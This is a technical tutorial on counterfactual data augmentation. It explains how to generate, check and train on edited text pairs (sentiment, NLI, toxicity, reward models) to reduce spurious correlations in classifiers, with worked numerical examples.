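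The 80.3% score is only 13.6 points above the 66.7% that a judge would get by rejecting every label, because the judge had to accept or reject each of three possible labels for every example. Qwen3-32B accepted 72.7% of the correct labels and rejected 84.1% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if 90% of a batch of edits had the intended label, the judge would discard about a quarter of those edits, and 2.4% of the edits it accepted would have the wrong label, down from 10% in the full batch. If only 60% of the batch had the intended label, 13% of the accepted edits would still be wrong.

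Ordinary examples are easier. When people checked 100 of UNMASK's accepted edits across NLI and toxicity, 94 had correct labels and 98 had removed the intended pattern. With a sample this size, the true share of correct labels could be from about 87% to 97%.

A reasonable procedure is to have a judge from another model family filter the edits, then have people label a random sample of those it accepts without telling them the intended label. How much a better judge improves the trained classifier is unclear. In *Truth or Twist*, classifiers for news topics tended to be better when the judge agreed more with people (a rank correlation of 0.41), but the relationship was weak on the other two tasks.

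### The size of the edit

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, convert it into a closeness score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{closeness}(x,x') = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

where $|x|$ is the length of text $x$. An example pair in *Truth or Twist* is easy to score by hand, counting in words. The seed begins "Allows us to hope that nolan is poised to embark a major career", and the edited text begins "Dashes any hope that Nolan is poised to embark on a major career". Six more words follow, the same in both, so each text has 19 words. The edits are:

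| Edit | Needed to change the sentiment? |
|---|---|
| Replace "Allows" with "Dashes" | Yes |
| Replace "us" with "any" | Yes |
| Delete "to" | Yes |
| Replace "nolan" with "Nolan" | No |
| Insert "on" after "embark" | No |

The distance is 5 and the closeness is 1 − 5/19, or about 0.74. That's a fairly small edit, but two of the five changes only correct the seed's capitalization and grammar.

Edit distance treats a harmless rephrasing and a change of meaning alike, so many papers also report semantic similarity. A pretrained model turns each text into a vector $e(x)$, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

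$$\text{sim}(x,x') = \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(x')\|}$$

A very low score on either measure usually means the editor wrote a new text instead of changing the old one. A very high score isn't necessarily good, since leaving the seed untouched would score 1. When OLMo2-7B edited NLI hypotheses, an older method called CGG reached an average similarity of 0.95, but only 25% of its edits changed BERT's prediction. Wang and colleagues' iFlip, with confidence as feedback, had a similarity of 0.87, and 83% of its edits changed the prediction.

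Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the edits fell on words people had marked as evidence for the label. They had ten language models edit texts to reverse the models' own predictions. Larger models succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.87 with model size) and put more of their edits on the marked words (0.78), but size was much more weakly correlated with how close the edited text stayed to the original (0.32). The more successful models were mainly better at choosing where to edit. Instructing a model to find the key words first and then change them made the edits smaller and put more of them on the marked words, but reversed fewer predictions.

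The smallest edit can also leave text that contradicts the new label, as the antonym substitution did in the review of Penn's film. Even when the label is right, a very small edit may change too few of the relevant words for the classifier to learn much. A better rule is to choose the smallest edit that produces a coherent text with a clear label.

### The held-fixed attributes

The size of an edit doesn't show which attributes changed. In a review, replacing "horror" with "romantic" is as small an edit as replacing "dull" with "gripping", but it changes the genre instead of the sentiment. To check whether genre stayed the same, one can train a separate genre classifier and compare its scores on the two texts in each pair. Other attributes need their own classifiers, except length, which can be counted.

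Here are invented scores for ten pairs of film reviews, where 1 means certainly horror or very formal:

| Pair | Verdict changed to | Horror, seed → edited | Change | Formality, seed → edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 0.91 → 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.40 → 0.52 | +0.12 |
| 2 | Positive | 0.88 → 0.12 | −0.76 | 0.35 → 0.44 | +0.09 |
| 3 | Positive | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.60 | +0.09 |
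| 4 | Positive | 0.95 → 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.28 → 0.43 | +0.15 |
| 5 | Positive | 0.12 → 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.46 → 0.56 | +0.10 |
| 6 | Negative | 0.05 → 0.08 | +0.03 | 0.55 → 0.63 | +0.08 |
| 7 | Negative | 0.10 → 0.82 | +0.72 | 0.38 → 0.50 | +0.12 |
| 8 | Negative | 0.86 → 0.88 | +0.02 | 0.42 → 0.55 | +0.13 |
| 9 | Negative | 0.04 → 0.05 | +0.01 | 0.60 → 0.67 | +0.07 |
| 10 | Negative | 0.09 → 0.11 | +0.02 | 0.33 → 0.43 | +0.10 |

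The horror score falls by 0.17 on average when the verdict becomes positive and rises by 0.16 when it becomes negative. This is *leakage*, an unintended change in an attribute that the edit should have left alone. The average change over all ten pairs is only −0.005 because the two shifts nearly cancel. Among the seeds, negative reviews average 0.59 on horror and positive ones 0.23. Edits without leakage would have closed that gap in the combined set, but it only shrinks to 0.49 against 0.32, so nearly half of the spurious correlation remains. Pairs 2 and 7 cause almost all of the leakage, and redoing or dropping them would fix it.

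The edited review scores about 0.1 higher on formality than the original in every pair, whether the edit makes the verdict positive or negative, so no single pair accounts for the rise. In the combined set, positive and negative reviews both average 0.48, and formality can't predict the verdict. The audit should therefore report changes separately for each direction of the edit as well as overall.

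Language models often cause this kind of drift. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports an audit in which classifiers predicted an author's traits from original texts and from language-model rewrites. For the rewrites, the classifiers more often predicted that the author was older and had stronger moral concerns. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to edit only grammar.

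Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured the unrequested changes in rewrites. They scored texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and treated each rewrite as a movement in this four-dimensional space. They then divided the movement at right angles to the request by the total movement. If a rewrite raises formality by 0.3 as requested and reading difficulty by 0.4 unasked, the total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ and the measure is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The best model they tested, Llama3.3-70B, had a median of 0.718. Their requests included unusual combinations, such as more formal but shorter, so ordinary sentiment edits may score better.

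Telling the models not to change anything else didn't help. Generating many versions and keeping the one closest to the request helped, although it took a lot of compute. The same approach would work for pairs, by generating several edits of each seed and keeping the one whose scores change least on the attributes meant to stay fixed.

The audit is only as reliable as its classifiers. A genre classifier trained on mostly negative reviews of horror films may treat "dull" as a sign of horror, so its horror score will fall when an editor changes "dull" to "gripping". Its training data should therefore contain equal shares of positive and negative reviews in each genre. A language model can also do the scoring. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used one to score original and edited transcripts on qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and to flag invented figures and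 false statements, which a classifier for a single attribute would miss.

### Traces of editing

An audit covers only the attributes someone thought of. A broader check is to train a model to tell seed texts from edited ones and test it on pairs it hasn't seen. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ in some systematic way. Kaushik and colleagues ran this test because they worried that a classifier might learn to recognize edited texts and treat them differently:

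| Model | Reviews | NLI, premise edited | NLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the larger group | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SVM | 67.4% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Naïve Bayes | 69.2% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| BERT | 77.3% | 64.8% | 69.7% |

The baseline for NLI is 66.7% because each seed has two edited versions of each kind. BERT's accuracy was within about three points of that, so the test showed little trace of editing. On reviews, BERT clearly distinguished edited texts from originals.

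Part of that result may come from the spurious correlation itself. Suppose 70 of 100 horror seeds are negative, 70 of 100 romance seeds are positive, and the edits reverse every verdict. The 100 positive horror reviews are then 30 seeds and 70 edited reviews. A model that labels positive horror and negative romance reviews "edited" and all others "seed" will be right 70% of the time, even if every edit is perfect. The SVM and naïve Bayes add up evidence from separate words, so they can't use such combinations of genre and verdict. Their scores of 67% and 69% are better evidence that some words are more common in edited reviews.

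Traces of editing do little harm if they are equally common under each label, as the extra formality was in the ten pairs. They become a problem when people edit in only one direction. Removing an attack from a comment is easier than inventing one, so a team working on toxicity might only turn toxic comments into harmless ones. If the editing model also corrects spelling, the classifier can learn that well-spelled comments are harmless.

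Even when both directions are equally common, a classifier that recognizes edited texts could still treat "horror" as a negative sign in seeds and a positive sign in edited texts. This rule would fit the training data well, but the reviews it classifies in use will be unedited, so it would treat "horror" as negative again. BERT is flexible enough to learn such a rule. Its 77.3% shows that it can detect the edits, but only a test on other data can show whether it has learned this rule.

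### Rewriting the rewrite

If rewriting always leaves the same traces, comparing two rewritten texts should cancel them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, use this idea to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model, which is a model that scores the quality of a chatbot's answers. They have GPT-4o rewrite a text to remove the attribute, then rewrite the result to restore it. For a text $y$ that has the attribute, the estimated effect on the score $R$ is

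$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)),$$

where $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute absent ($w=0$) or present ($w=1$). The seed's own score drops out.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its quality. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original review with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole dataset, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near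 zero.

The method assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. If $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the scores with and without the attribute, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the contributions of the traces left by the first and second rewrites, then the difference is $(a_1 + t_2) - (a_0 + t_1)$. Since $t_1$ and $t_2$ have the same average, they cancel when the difference is averaged over many texts, leaving the average of $a_1 - a_0$.

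Reber and colleagues correct a measurement and don't train classifiers on the results, but one could build training pairs the same way, using the twice-rewritten text in place of the seed. Both texts would then have the corrected spelling and the extra formality. Rewriting 25,000 IMDb reviews twice cost them about $60. One drawback is that the classifier would train only on machine-written text, although it may have to label text written by people.

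Rewriting twice doesn't remove leakage, because leakage depends on the direction of the edit. If a model makes the film less frightening when it makes a review positive, and more frightening when it makes one negative, the two rewrites will still differ in genre. The second rewrite may also fail to restore what the first one removed. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot responded by asking what "task rabbit" meant. Both the positive rewrite and the rewrite meant to make the answer negative again explained the service confidently.

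## Training on the pairs

The simplest way to use the checked pairs is to pool them, which means adding the edited texts to the seed texts and training as usual. With $n$ seed texts $x_i$, their edited versions $x_i'$, and the labels $y_i$ and $y_i'$, training then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\ell(f(x_i'),y_i')\big].$$

Every text has its own term in this sum, so shuffling the edited texts among the seeds would not change the total. Pooling still balances the labels for words like "horror", but the training procedure has no record of which two texts belong together. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that this discards valuable information. We know from a pair that changing "dull" to "gripping" was enough to reverse the label, but a classifier trained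 on the pool can only learn this from patterns across the whole collection.

Several training objectives restore the information by adding a term that compares the two texts of a pair.

### Aligning the gradient with the edit

Teney and colleagues' method, *gradient supervision*, is for label-changing pairs. It treats each text as a list of numbers, such as the average of its words' vectors. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ gives the direction in which a small change to those numbers would raise the classifier's output fastest. If $d$ is the difference between the two texts, taken from the negative to the positive one, the gradient should point the same way as $d$. The extra loss is

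$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot d}{\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|d\|},$$

and training minimizes the usual loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{GS}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term.

Suppose a review has just two features, opinion (−1 for "dull", +1 for "gripping") and genre (−1 for horror, +1 for romance). The dull horror review is $(-1,-1)$ and its edited version is $(1,-1)$, so $d = (2,0)$. A linear classifier with weights $(3,1)$ gives them scores of −4 and 2, which have the correct signs. Its gradient equals its weights, so $\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - 3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.05$. The loss is zero only when the genre weight is zero, so it penalizes the use of genre even though both predictions are right.

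This precision is a drawback if the pair contains an error. If the editor also turned the horror film into a romance, $d$ becomes $(2,2)$. The weights $(1,1)$ now have zero loss, while the correct weights $(1,0)$ have a loss of 0.29. If many pairs contained this same error, the classifier would learn to use genre.

Teney and colleagues tested an extreme version of this error by matching texts at random. They used small classifiers that ignore word order:

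| Training | Edited IMDb reviews | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 88.7% | 87.4% | 42.4% |
| With gradient supervision, true pairs | 91.2% | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| With gradient supervision, random pairs | 52.0% | 57.4% | 45.7% |

Random pairs lowered the classifier's accuracy almost to chance on sentiment. On MNLI, they did nearly as well as true pairs, so most of the 4.4-point gain there can't come from pairing the texts correctly. The weight $\lambda$ was 20 for sentiment and only 0.01 for natural language inference (NLI), which may be why random pairs did so little damage on MNLI.

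Gradient supervision helps larger models less reliably. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) retested it on four pretrained models, using the human edits of IMDb and SNLI. Compared with pooling, gradient supervision raised average out-of-distribution accuracy in five of eight cases and lowered it in three, with changes ranging from a 1.9-point loss to a 1.5-point gain.

### Penalizing different outputs

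For label-preserving pairs, the natural requirement is that both texts get the same output. Garg and colleagues call their version *counterfactual logit pairing*. A logit $g(x)$ is the classifier's score before its conversion into a probability $p$, so $g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_{x}\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{x}|g(x)-g(x')|,$$

where $x'$ is a copy of $x$ with its identity words replaced at random.

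The table shows how this affected a toxicity classifier's probabilities for two harmless sentences. The last column gives the average difference in probability across identity swaps in short harmless comments.

| Training | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Difference in logits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 7.8 | 0.140 |
| Pooled with edited copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 0.127 |
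| Logit pairing, $\lambda=5$ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.002 |

Pooling barely reduced the gap, while logit pairing nearly removed it. All methods performed practically the same on the original task. But the reduction was mostly limited to the 35 identity terms used in training. For 12 other terms, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

An error here means the two texts should have had different labels, as with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The harm depends on $\lambda$. Suppose both texts are in the training data with their own correct labels, each is the other's swapped copy, and training can set each logit freely. The penalty then counts the difference between their logits twice, once for each text. If $\lambda$ is below one quarter, minimizing the total loss gives the toxic text a probability of $1-2\lambda$ of being toxic and the harmless one $2\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the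 probabilities are 90% and 10%, so the classifier still distinguishes the texts. At $\lambda = 0.25$ and above, both are 50%.

The measurements fit this pattern. On toxic comments, where more of the swaps should change the label, the average gap was 0.241 with ordinary training, 0.165 with $\lambda = 0.05$ and 0.010 with $\lambda = 1$. Among toxic comments with identity terms, Garg and colleagues also found 83 that the ordinary classifier caught and the $\lambda = 5$ classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that swapping the identity word should change the label in 27 of them.

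One variant applied the penalty only to harmless comments, but this didn't solve the problem. The gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029, because training had made the internal representations of the identity words nearly identical, and the classifier uses the same representations for every comment. It would be better to find the unsuitable pairs individually. A possible signal, from *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021), is that swapping the group in a stereotyped sentence can make the sentence less likely. One of the paper's examples is "Communists and dictators are desperate to get rid of god".

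### Contrastive losses

A *contrastive loss* acts on the network's internal representations of texts, pulling those with the same label together and pushing those with different labels apart. Qiu and colleagues use it because they worry that ordinary training on label-changing pairs concentrates too much weight on the edited words. For a text $i$, another text $p$ with the same label, and the texts $n$ in the same batch with other labels, the loss is

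$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}+\sum_{n}e^{s_{in}/\tau}},$$

averaged over the choices of $p$. Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of two representations, and a smaller $\tau$ increases the influence of the most similar texts. The total loss is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{CL}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_{CE}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss.

A negative review might have a similarity of 0.6 to another negative review, 0.9 to its edited version, and 0.1 to an unrelated positive review. With $\tau = 0.5$, the three exponentials are 3.3, 6.0 and 1.2, and the loss is $-\ln(3.3/10.6) = 1.16$. If training lowers the similarity to the edited version to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.60.

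The edited version has the largest effect because it is the text most similar to the seed that has a different label. To separate the two, the model has to use the edited words, whereas it can use many other differences to separate the seed from an unrelated review. Qiu and colleagues found that larger batches, which contain more unrelated texts, improved accuracy at first, but then it leveled off or fell slightly.

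They also tested whether it matters that a seed and its edits are in the same batch. These are BERT's average accuracies on the out-of-distribution tests:

| Loss | Batches | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | Shuffled | 86.3% | 52.7% |
| Classification only | Pairs together | 86.6% | 53.5% |
| With contrastive loss | Shuffled | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| With contrastive loss | Pairs together | 87.7% | 55.6% |

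Both changes helped slightly. The contrastive loss improved results even when batches were shuffled, so that a seed and its edited version were seldom in the same batch. Part of its benefit therefore doesn't depend on the pairing.

If an edit failed to change the label, the loss pushes apart two texts that should be close together. In the example above, the edited version's exponential is five times that of the unrelated review, so a failed edit would count about five times as much as a wrong label on the unrelated review. Qiu and colleagues used only human edits and warn that edits by language models may be noisier. They also got better NLI results by leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss (55.6% against 53.9%). Neutral sentence pairs have little in common with one another, so there is little reason to pull them together.

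### How many pairs to add and how to weight them

A few pairs have little effect on a large dataset. Suppose 70% of 10,000 horror reviews are negative and the budget covers editing 1,000 of them, chosen at random. About 700 of the edited versions will be positive and 300 negative, so 7,300 of the combined 11,000 reviews, or 66%, will be negative. Counting each edited version ten times would lower the share to 50%, but it would also give any editing mistakes ten times the weight.

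Training on several edits of each seed can improve accuracy more than training on one. Qiu and colleagues trained T5, another pretrained model, on SNLI seeds with one to four edits each. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 58.6% with one edit to 64.5% with four. They attribute the gain to the variety of the edits, but the number of training texts also grew from 3,300 to 8,300, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

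The set with four edits per seed also beat 20,000 original examples, which gave 61.2%. Almost all of the advantage came from one of the five tests, on word overlap, where the pairs gave 67.1% accuracy and the original examples 52.9%. On the other four, the average difference was about half a point. On SNLI itself, the original examples gave 85.1% and the pairs 80.1%. Pairs are therefore an efficient way to correct a particular shortcut, and it makes sense to keep plenty of ordinary data alongside them.

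### Choosing which edits people should label

When people label only some of the edits, it helps to choose the most informative ones. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the editing model Polyjuice to make eight kinds of edit, such as adding a negation or deleting a phrase. Only some of these edits change the label. People labeled 100 of every 1,000 edited texts, and a second classifier labeled the rest.

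This second classifier gets the seed, the seed's label and the edited text, along with the main classifier's predictions for both texts. That makes its task easier than classifying the edited text alone. For example, the main classifier may label "this movie was supposed to be amazing" positive because of "amazing". The second classifier only has to learn that inserting "supposed to be" usually reverses praise.

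To choose edits for people to label, the method runs the second classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off. It then computes

$$H\big[\text{average prediction}\big] - \text{average of } H\big[\text{each prediction}\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. If every run gives a text a 50% chance of being positive, the score is $1-1=0$. The text may simply be ambiguous, and a human label would teach the classifier little. If half the runs say 95% and the other half 5%, the average is again 50%, but the score is $1-0.29=0.71$. The runs disagree, so a label would settle something. In the full method, Polyjuice also generates more edits of this uncertain kind, so the selection applies to the edited texts and not directly to the seeds.

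With human labels for 10% of the 1,000 edits, the main classifier did about as well on held-out edited texts as one trained with human labels for all of them. On sentiment, its average error across the eight kinds of edit was 1.9%, compared with 19.2% without edited texts. But training on the 100 human-labeled texts alone reduced the error to 5.0%, so they account for most of the improvement.

The test edits also came from Polyjuice, so a classifier could do well by learning patterns in Polyjuice's output. In one published example, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labeled positive and the same sentence with "not" is labeled negative, although neither expresses much of an opinion. The results on text from other sources are therefore more informative. The error rate on Amazon reviews fell from 20.0% to 12.9%, or to 17.2% without the selection step. It rose to 21.5% when most edits were given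 their seed's label.

Balashankar and colleagues also compare the 12.9% with 11.7% for a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. An earlier version of their paper, *Improving Robustness through Pairwise Generative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2022), gave the second figure as 16.7%, so it is unclear how close the method comes to training on the target source.

### A complete pipeline for NLI

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) tests a classifier for spurious correlations and then retrains it. The classifier is ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT, trained on the roughly 550,000 examples of SNLI. It reached 89.4% accuracy, and a version given only the hypotheses reached 61.6%.

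The first step is to find two-word phrases in the hypotheses that go with a label. For a phrase $w$ and label $l$, the score is

$$\log(\text{count}(w,l))\cdot\log\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}.$$

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, so its score is about $\ln 1784 \times \ln 3 = 8.2$. "In the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of those examples are contradictions, so its score is about 2.2. The usual version of this measure multiplies by the count instead of its logarithm and ranks "in the" first.

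Jaimes then sampled training examples containing the 20 top-scoring phrases and had gpt-5-mini edit each premise to change the label, without changing the hypothesis. In one pair, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the edited premise puts two boys on a trampoline "inside". Entailments became contradictions and vice versa, while neutral examples became one or the other in equal numbers. Each hypothesis now appears with two labels, so the share of contradictions among examples with "nobody is" falls from 100% to 50%.

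Two models, gpt-5-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, judged whether each edit was small, natural and correctly labeled, and the pipeline kept only edits that both accepted. One of the two had also written the edits, so it was checking its own work. Requiring agreement from a second model family reduces that problem. It doesn't reduce the problem that the prompt told both judges the intended label.

This left 14,631 pairs for training. Jaimes trained the classifier further for three rounds, each using all the pairs plus 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples, one for every text in the pairs. The ordinary examples were a new random sample each round, and the learning rate was one-fiftieth of the original so that the classifier changed slowly. A control run used the pairs alone. The test set had 468 new pairs. The last column shows *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs with both texts labeled correctly.

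| Training | SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on test pairs | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then pairs and ordinary examples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Adding ordinary examples preserved most of the original accuracy without reducing pair accuracy. Jaimes attributes the larger drop in original accuracy in the control run to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier skills as it trains on new data. The mix of labels probably contributed too. No edit produces a neutral example, so only one in six texts in the pairs is neutral, compared with one in three in SNLI. A classifier trained only on the pairs would learn to predict neutral too rarely.

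The lack of neutral edits also allows a new shortcut, because a classifier that recognizes an edited premise can rule out "neutral". The test pairs come from the same pipeline, so testing on them can't reveal this shortcut. A second control, the classifier that sees only hypotheses, had a pair accuracy of zero. This confirms that a classifier can't solve a pair from the hypothesis alone, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts in the premises. There was no out-of-distribution test, and no comparison with pairs made from randomly chosen seeds, which would have shown whether searching for suspicious phrases was worth the effort.

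### Reward models

Developers use the scores from a reward model to train a chatbot. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where someone has marked the better one. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer $A_1$ is better than $A_2$ is

$$P(A_1 \succ A_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = R(A_1)-R(A_2),$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. A reward model is therefore a classifier of which answer people prefer, and it can learn spurious correlations in the same way. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, it may reward length.

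In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on both kinds of pair. To make the equivalent of label-changing pairs, a language model lists qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, and the better version gets the label "preferred".

The counterpart of a label-preserving pair is a tie. Srivastava and colleagues create ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. Two explanations of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about train tickets, so neither should win, whatever their length or formatting. Ties also counteract leakage. If making an answer less accurate also made it shorter, pairing the two versions under the original question teaches the model to reward length, but pairing them as a tie under an unrelated question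 teaches it not to reward length alone. This works without listing the spurious attributes in advance.

The loss adds the two parts:

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. A score difference of 2 in favor of the preferred answer costs 0.13. The same difference in a tied pair costs 1.13, and the cost of a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal.

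Before training, they kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong. This concentrates training on informative pairs, but also on mislabeled ones. Suppose 5% of the pairs are mislabeled, and the ordinary model judges 80% of all pairs correctly, whether or not their labels are right. If the filter keeps only the pairs where the model disagrees with the label, it keeps 20% of the correctly labeled pairs and 80% of the mislabeled ones, which raises the mislabeled share from 5% to about 17%.

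The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for a version based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
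| Both kinds of pair | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With a Bradley–Terry model, the average rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, although RRM did better on hard chat. Every variant trained with ties beat one trained on preference pairs alone.

These gains don't all come from ignoring spurious attributes. The benchmark reWordBench repeats such comparisons after paraphrasing or other changes that preserve meaning. The new model was more accurate than RRM on both RewardBench and reWordBench, but only slightly less sensitive to the changes. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench in relative terms, while RRM's was 21.5% lower.

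*DynaCF* (2026) measures this sensitivity on individual comparisons. It rewrites only the surface of the preferred answer, such as its formatting or tone, and records how much the score difference changes and whether the preference flips. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains the chatbot itself with paired objectives, using prompts that differ in a demographic detail. For all four groups it compared, every paired objective produced a smaller gap in average reward between the two sets of responses than ordinary training did.

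## Testing whether the classifier relies less on spurious features

Adding edited texts to a training set makes it larger, and most classifiers improve with more data of any kind. In the first experiments by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT labeled 82.2% of the edited test reviews correctly after training on 1,700 ordinary film reviews, 86.1% after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews, and 95.1% after training on the original 1,700 plus 1,700 edited versions. About four of the 13 points gained by adding the edited reviews therefore come from the extra data.

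Whether the pairs helped or hurt accuracy on ordinary test reviews depends on the comparison. BERT scored 88.5% when trained on the pairs, compared with 87.4% when trained on 1,700 ordinary reviews and 90.2% when trained on 3,400.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the classifier trained on the augmented set with a control, the same classifier trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. If edits and new examples differ in price, the two training sets can have equal total cost instead of equal size.

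Both classifiers should then label several kinds of text. Ordinary texts from the training source show whether training on the pairs reduces accuracy where spurious features still help. Edited texts show whether the classifier relies on the target attribute when the rest of the text is more typical of another label. Out-of-distribution texts show whether any improvement carries over to texts that nobody edited, which is usually the reason for making the pairs.

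The out-of-distribution test should also contain each label equally often. Suppose 80% of the test reviews are positive. A classifier that correctly labels 95% of the positive reviews and 65% of the negative ones scores 89%, while one that correctly labels 80% of each scores 80%. Both would score 80% on a balanced set.

### Why good results on edited texts prove little

Kaushik and colleagues split a single collection of edited reviews into training and test sets, so the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote both. To make a review positive, the workers often inserted words such as "great", "best" and "amazing". A classifier can learn such habits from the training edits and do well on the test edits without becoming better at judging other texts.

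There are signs that this happened. In the linear model described earlier, a classifier that ignores the spurious features is equally accurate on seed texts and clean edits. In the experiments, after training on pairs, all five kinds of classifier did better on edited reviews than on ordinary ones, BERT by 6.6 points.

The edited reviews don't seem to be easier in themselves. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four current language models label the same collection of reviews without training them on it. One of them, DeepSeek Flash, got 95.5% of the original reviews right and 92.0% of the edited ones. BERT trained on pairs did seven points worse than DeepSeek Flash on the original reviews but three points better on the edited ones. A small model from 2018 is unlikely to be better at classifying sentiment only when someone has edited the review, so it more likely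 learned how these editors write.

Joshi and He tested the problem by sorting human edits of natural language inference (NLI) examples by type. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time and compared it with a control trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. Training on pairs that differ by an inserted word or phrase raised accuracy on test edits of the same type from 74.9% to 79.3%. The same training lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on test edits that replaced words, and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits involving negation. They attribute these drops to low edit coverage, meaning that the edits change only some of the robust features.

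A test on edited texts is more convincing when the test edits come from different people than the training edits and were written under different instructions. If crowd workers wrote the training edits, the test can use the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues had experts write.

### Film reviews

The table gives results for classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 3,400 reviews each, either as 1,700 pairs or as 3,400 ordinary reviews. ELMo is an older language model that supplies word representations to a recurrent network.

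| Classifier | Ordinary reviews: pairs / control | Edited reviews: pairs / control |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 83.7% / 85.1% | 87.3% / 54.3% |
| Naïve Bayes | 86.1% / 82.4% | 91.2% / 48.2% |
| Bi-LSTM | 81.5% / 80.4% | 92.0% / 59.6% |
| ELMo with LSTM | 85.0% / 82.4% | 92.0% / 61.1% |
| BERT | 88.5% / 90.2% | 95.1% / 86.1% |

When trained without pairs, the older classifiers did badly on edited reviews, and doubling the number of ordinary training reviews hardly helped. The BERT control, also trained without pairs, scored only about four points lower on edited reviews than on ordinary ones, so there was a much smaller gap to close. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was more robust because of its earlier training on a large body of text, where the spurious patterns may not have held.

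They also write that the controls did slightly better on ordinary reviews, but this is true only of the SVM and BERT. The other three classifiers did better when trained on pairs. The test set has 488 reviews, so BERT's loss of 1.7 points is about eight reviews and could be chance. Its gain of nine points on edited reviews is 44 reviews.

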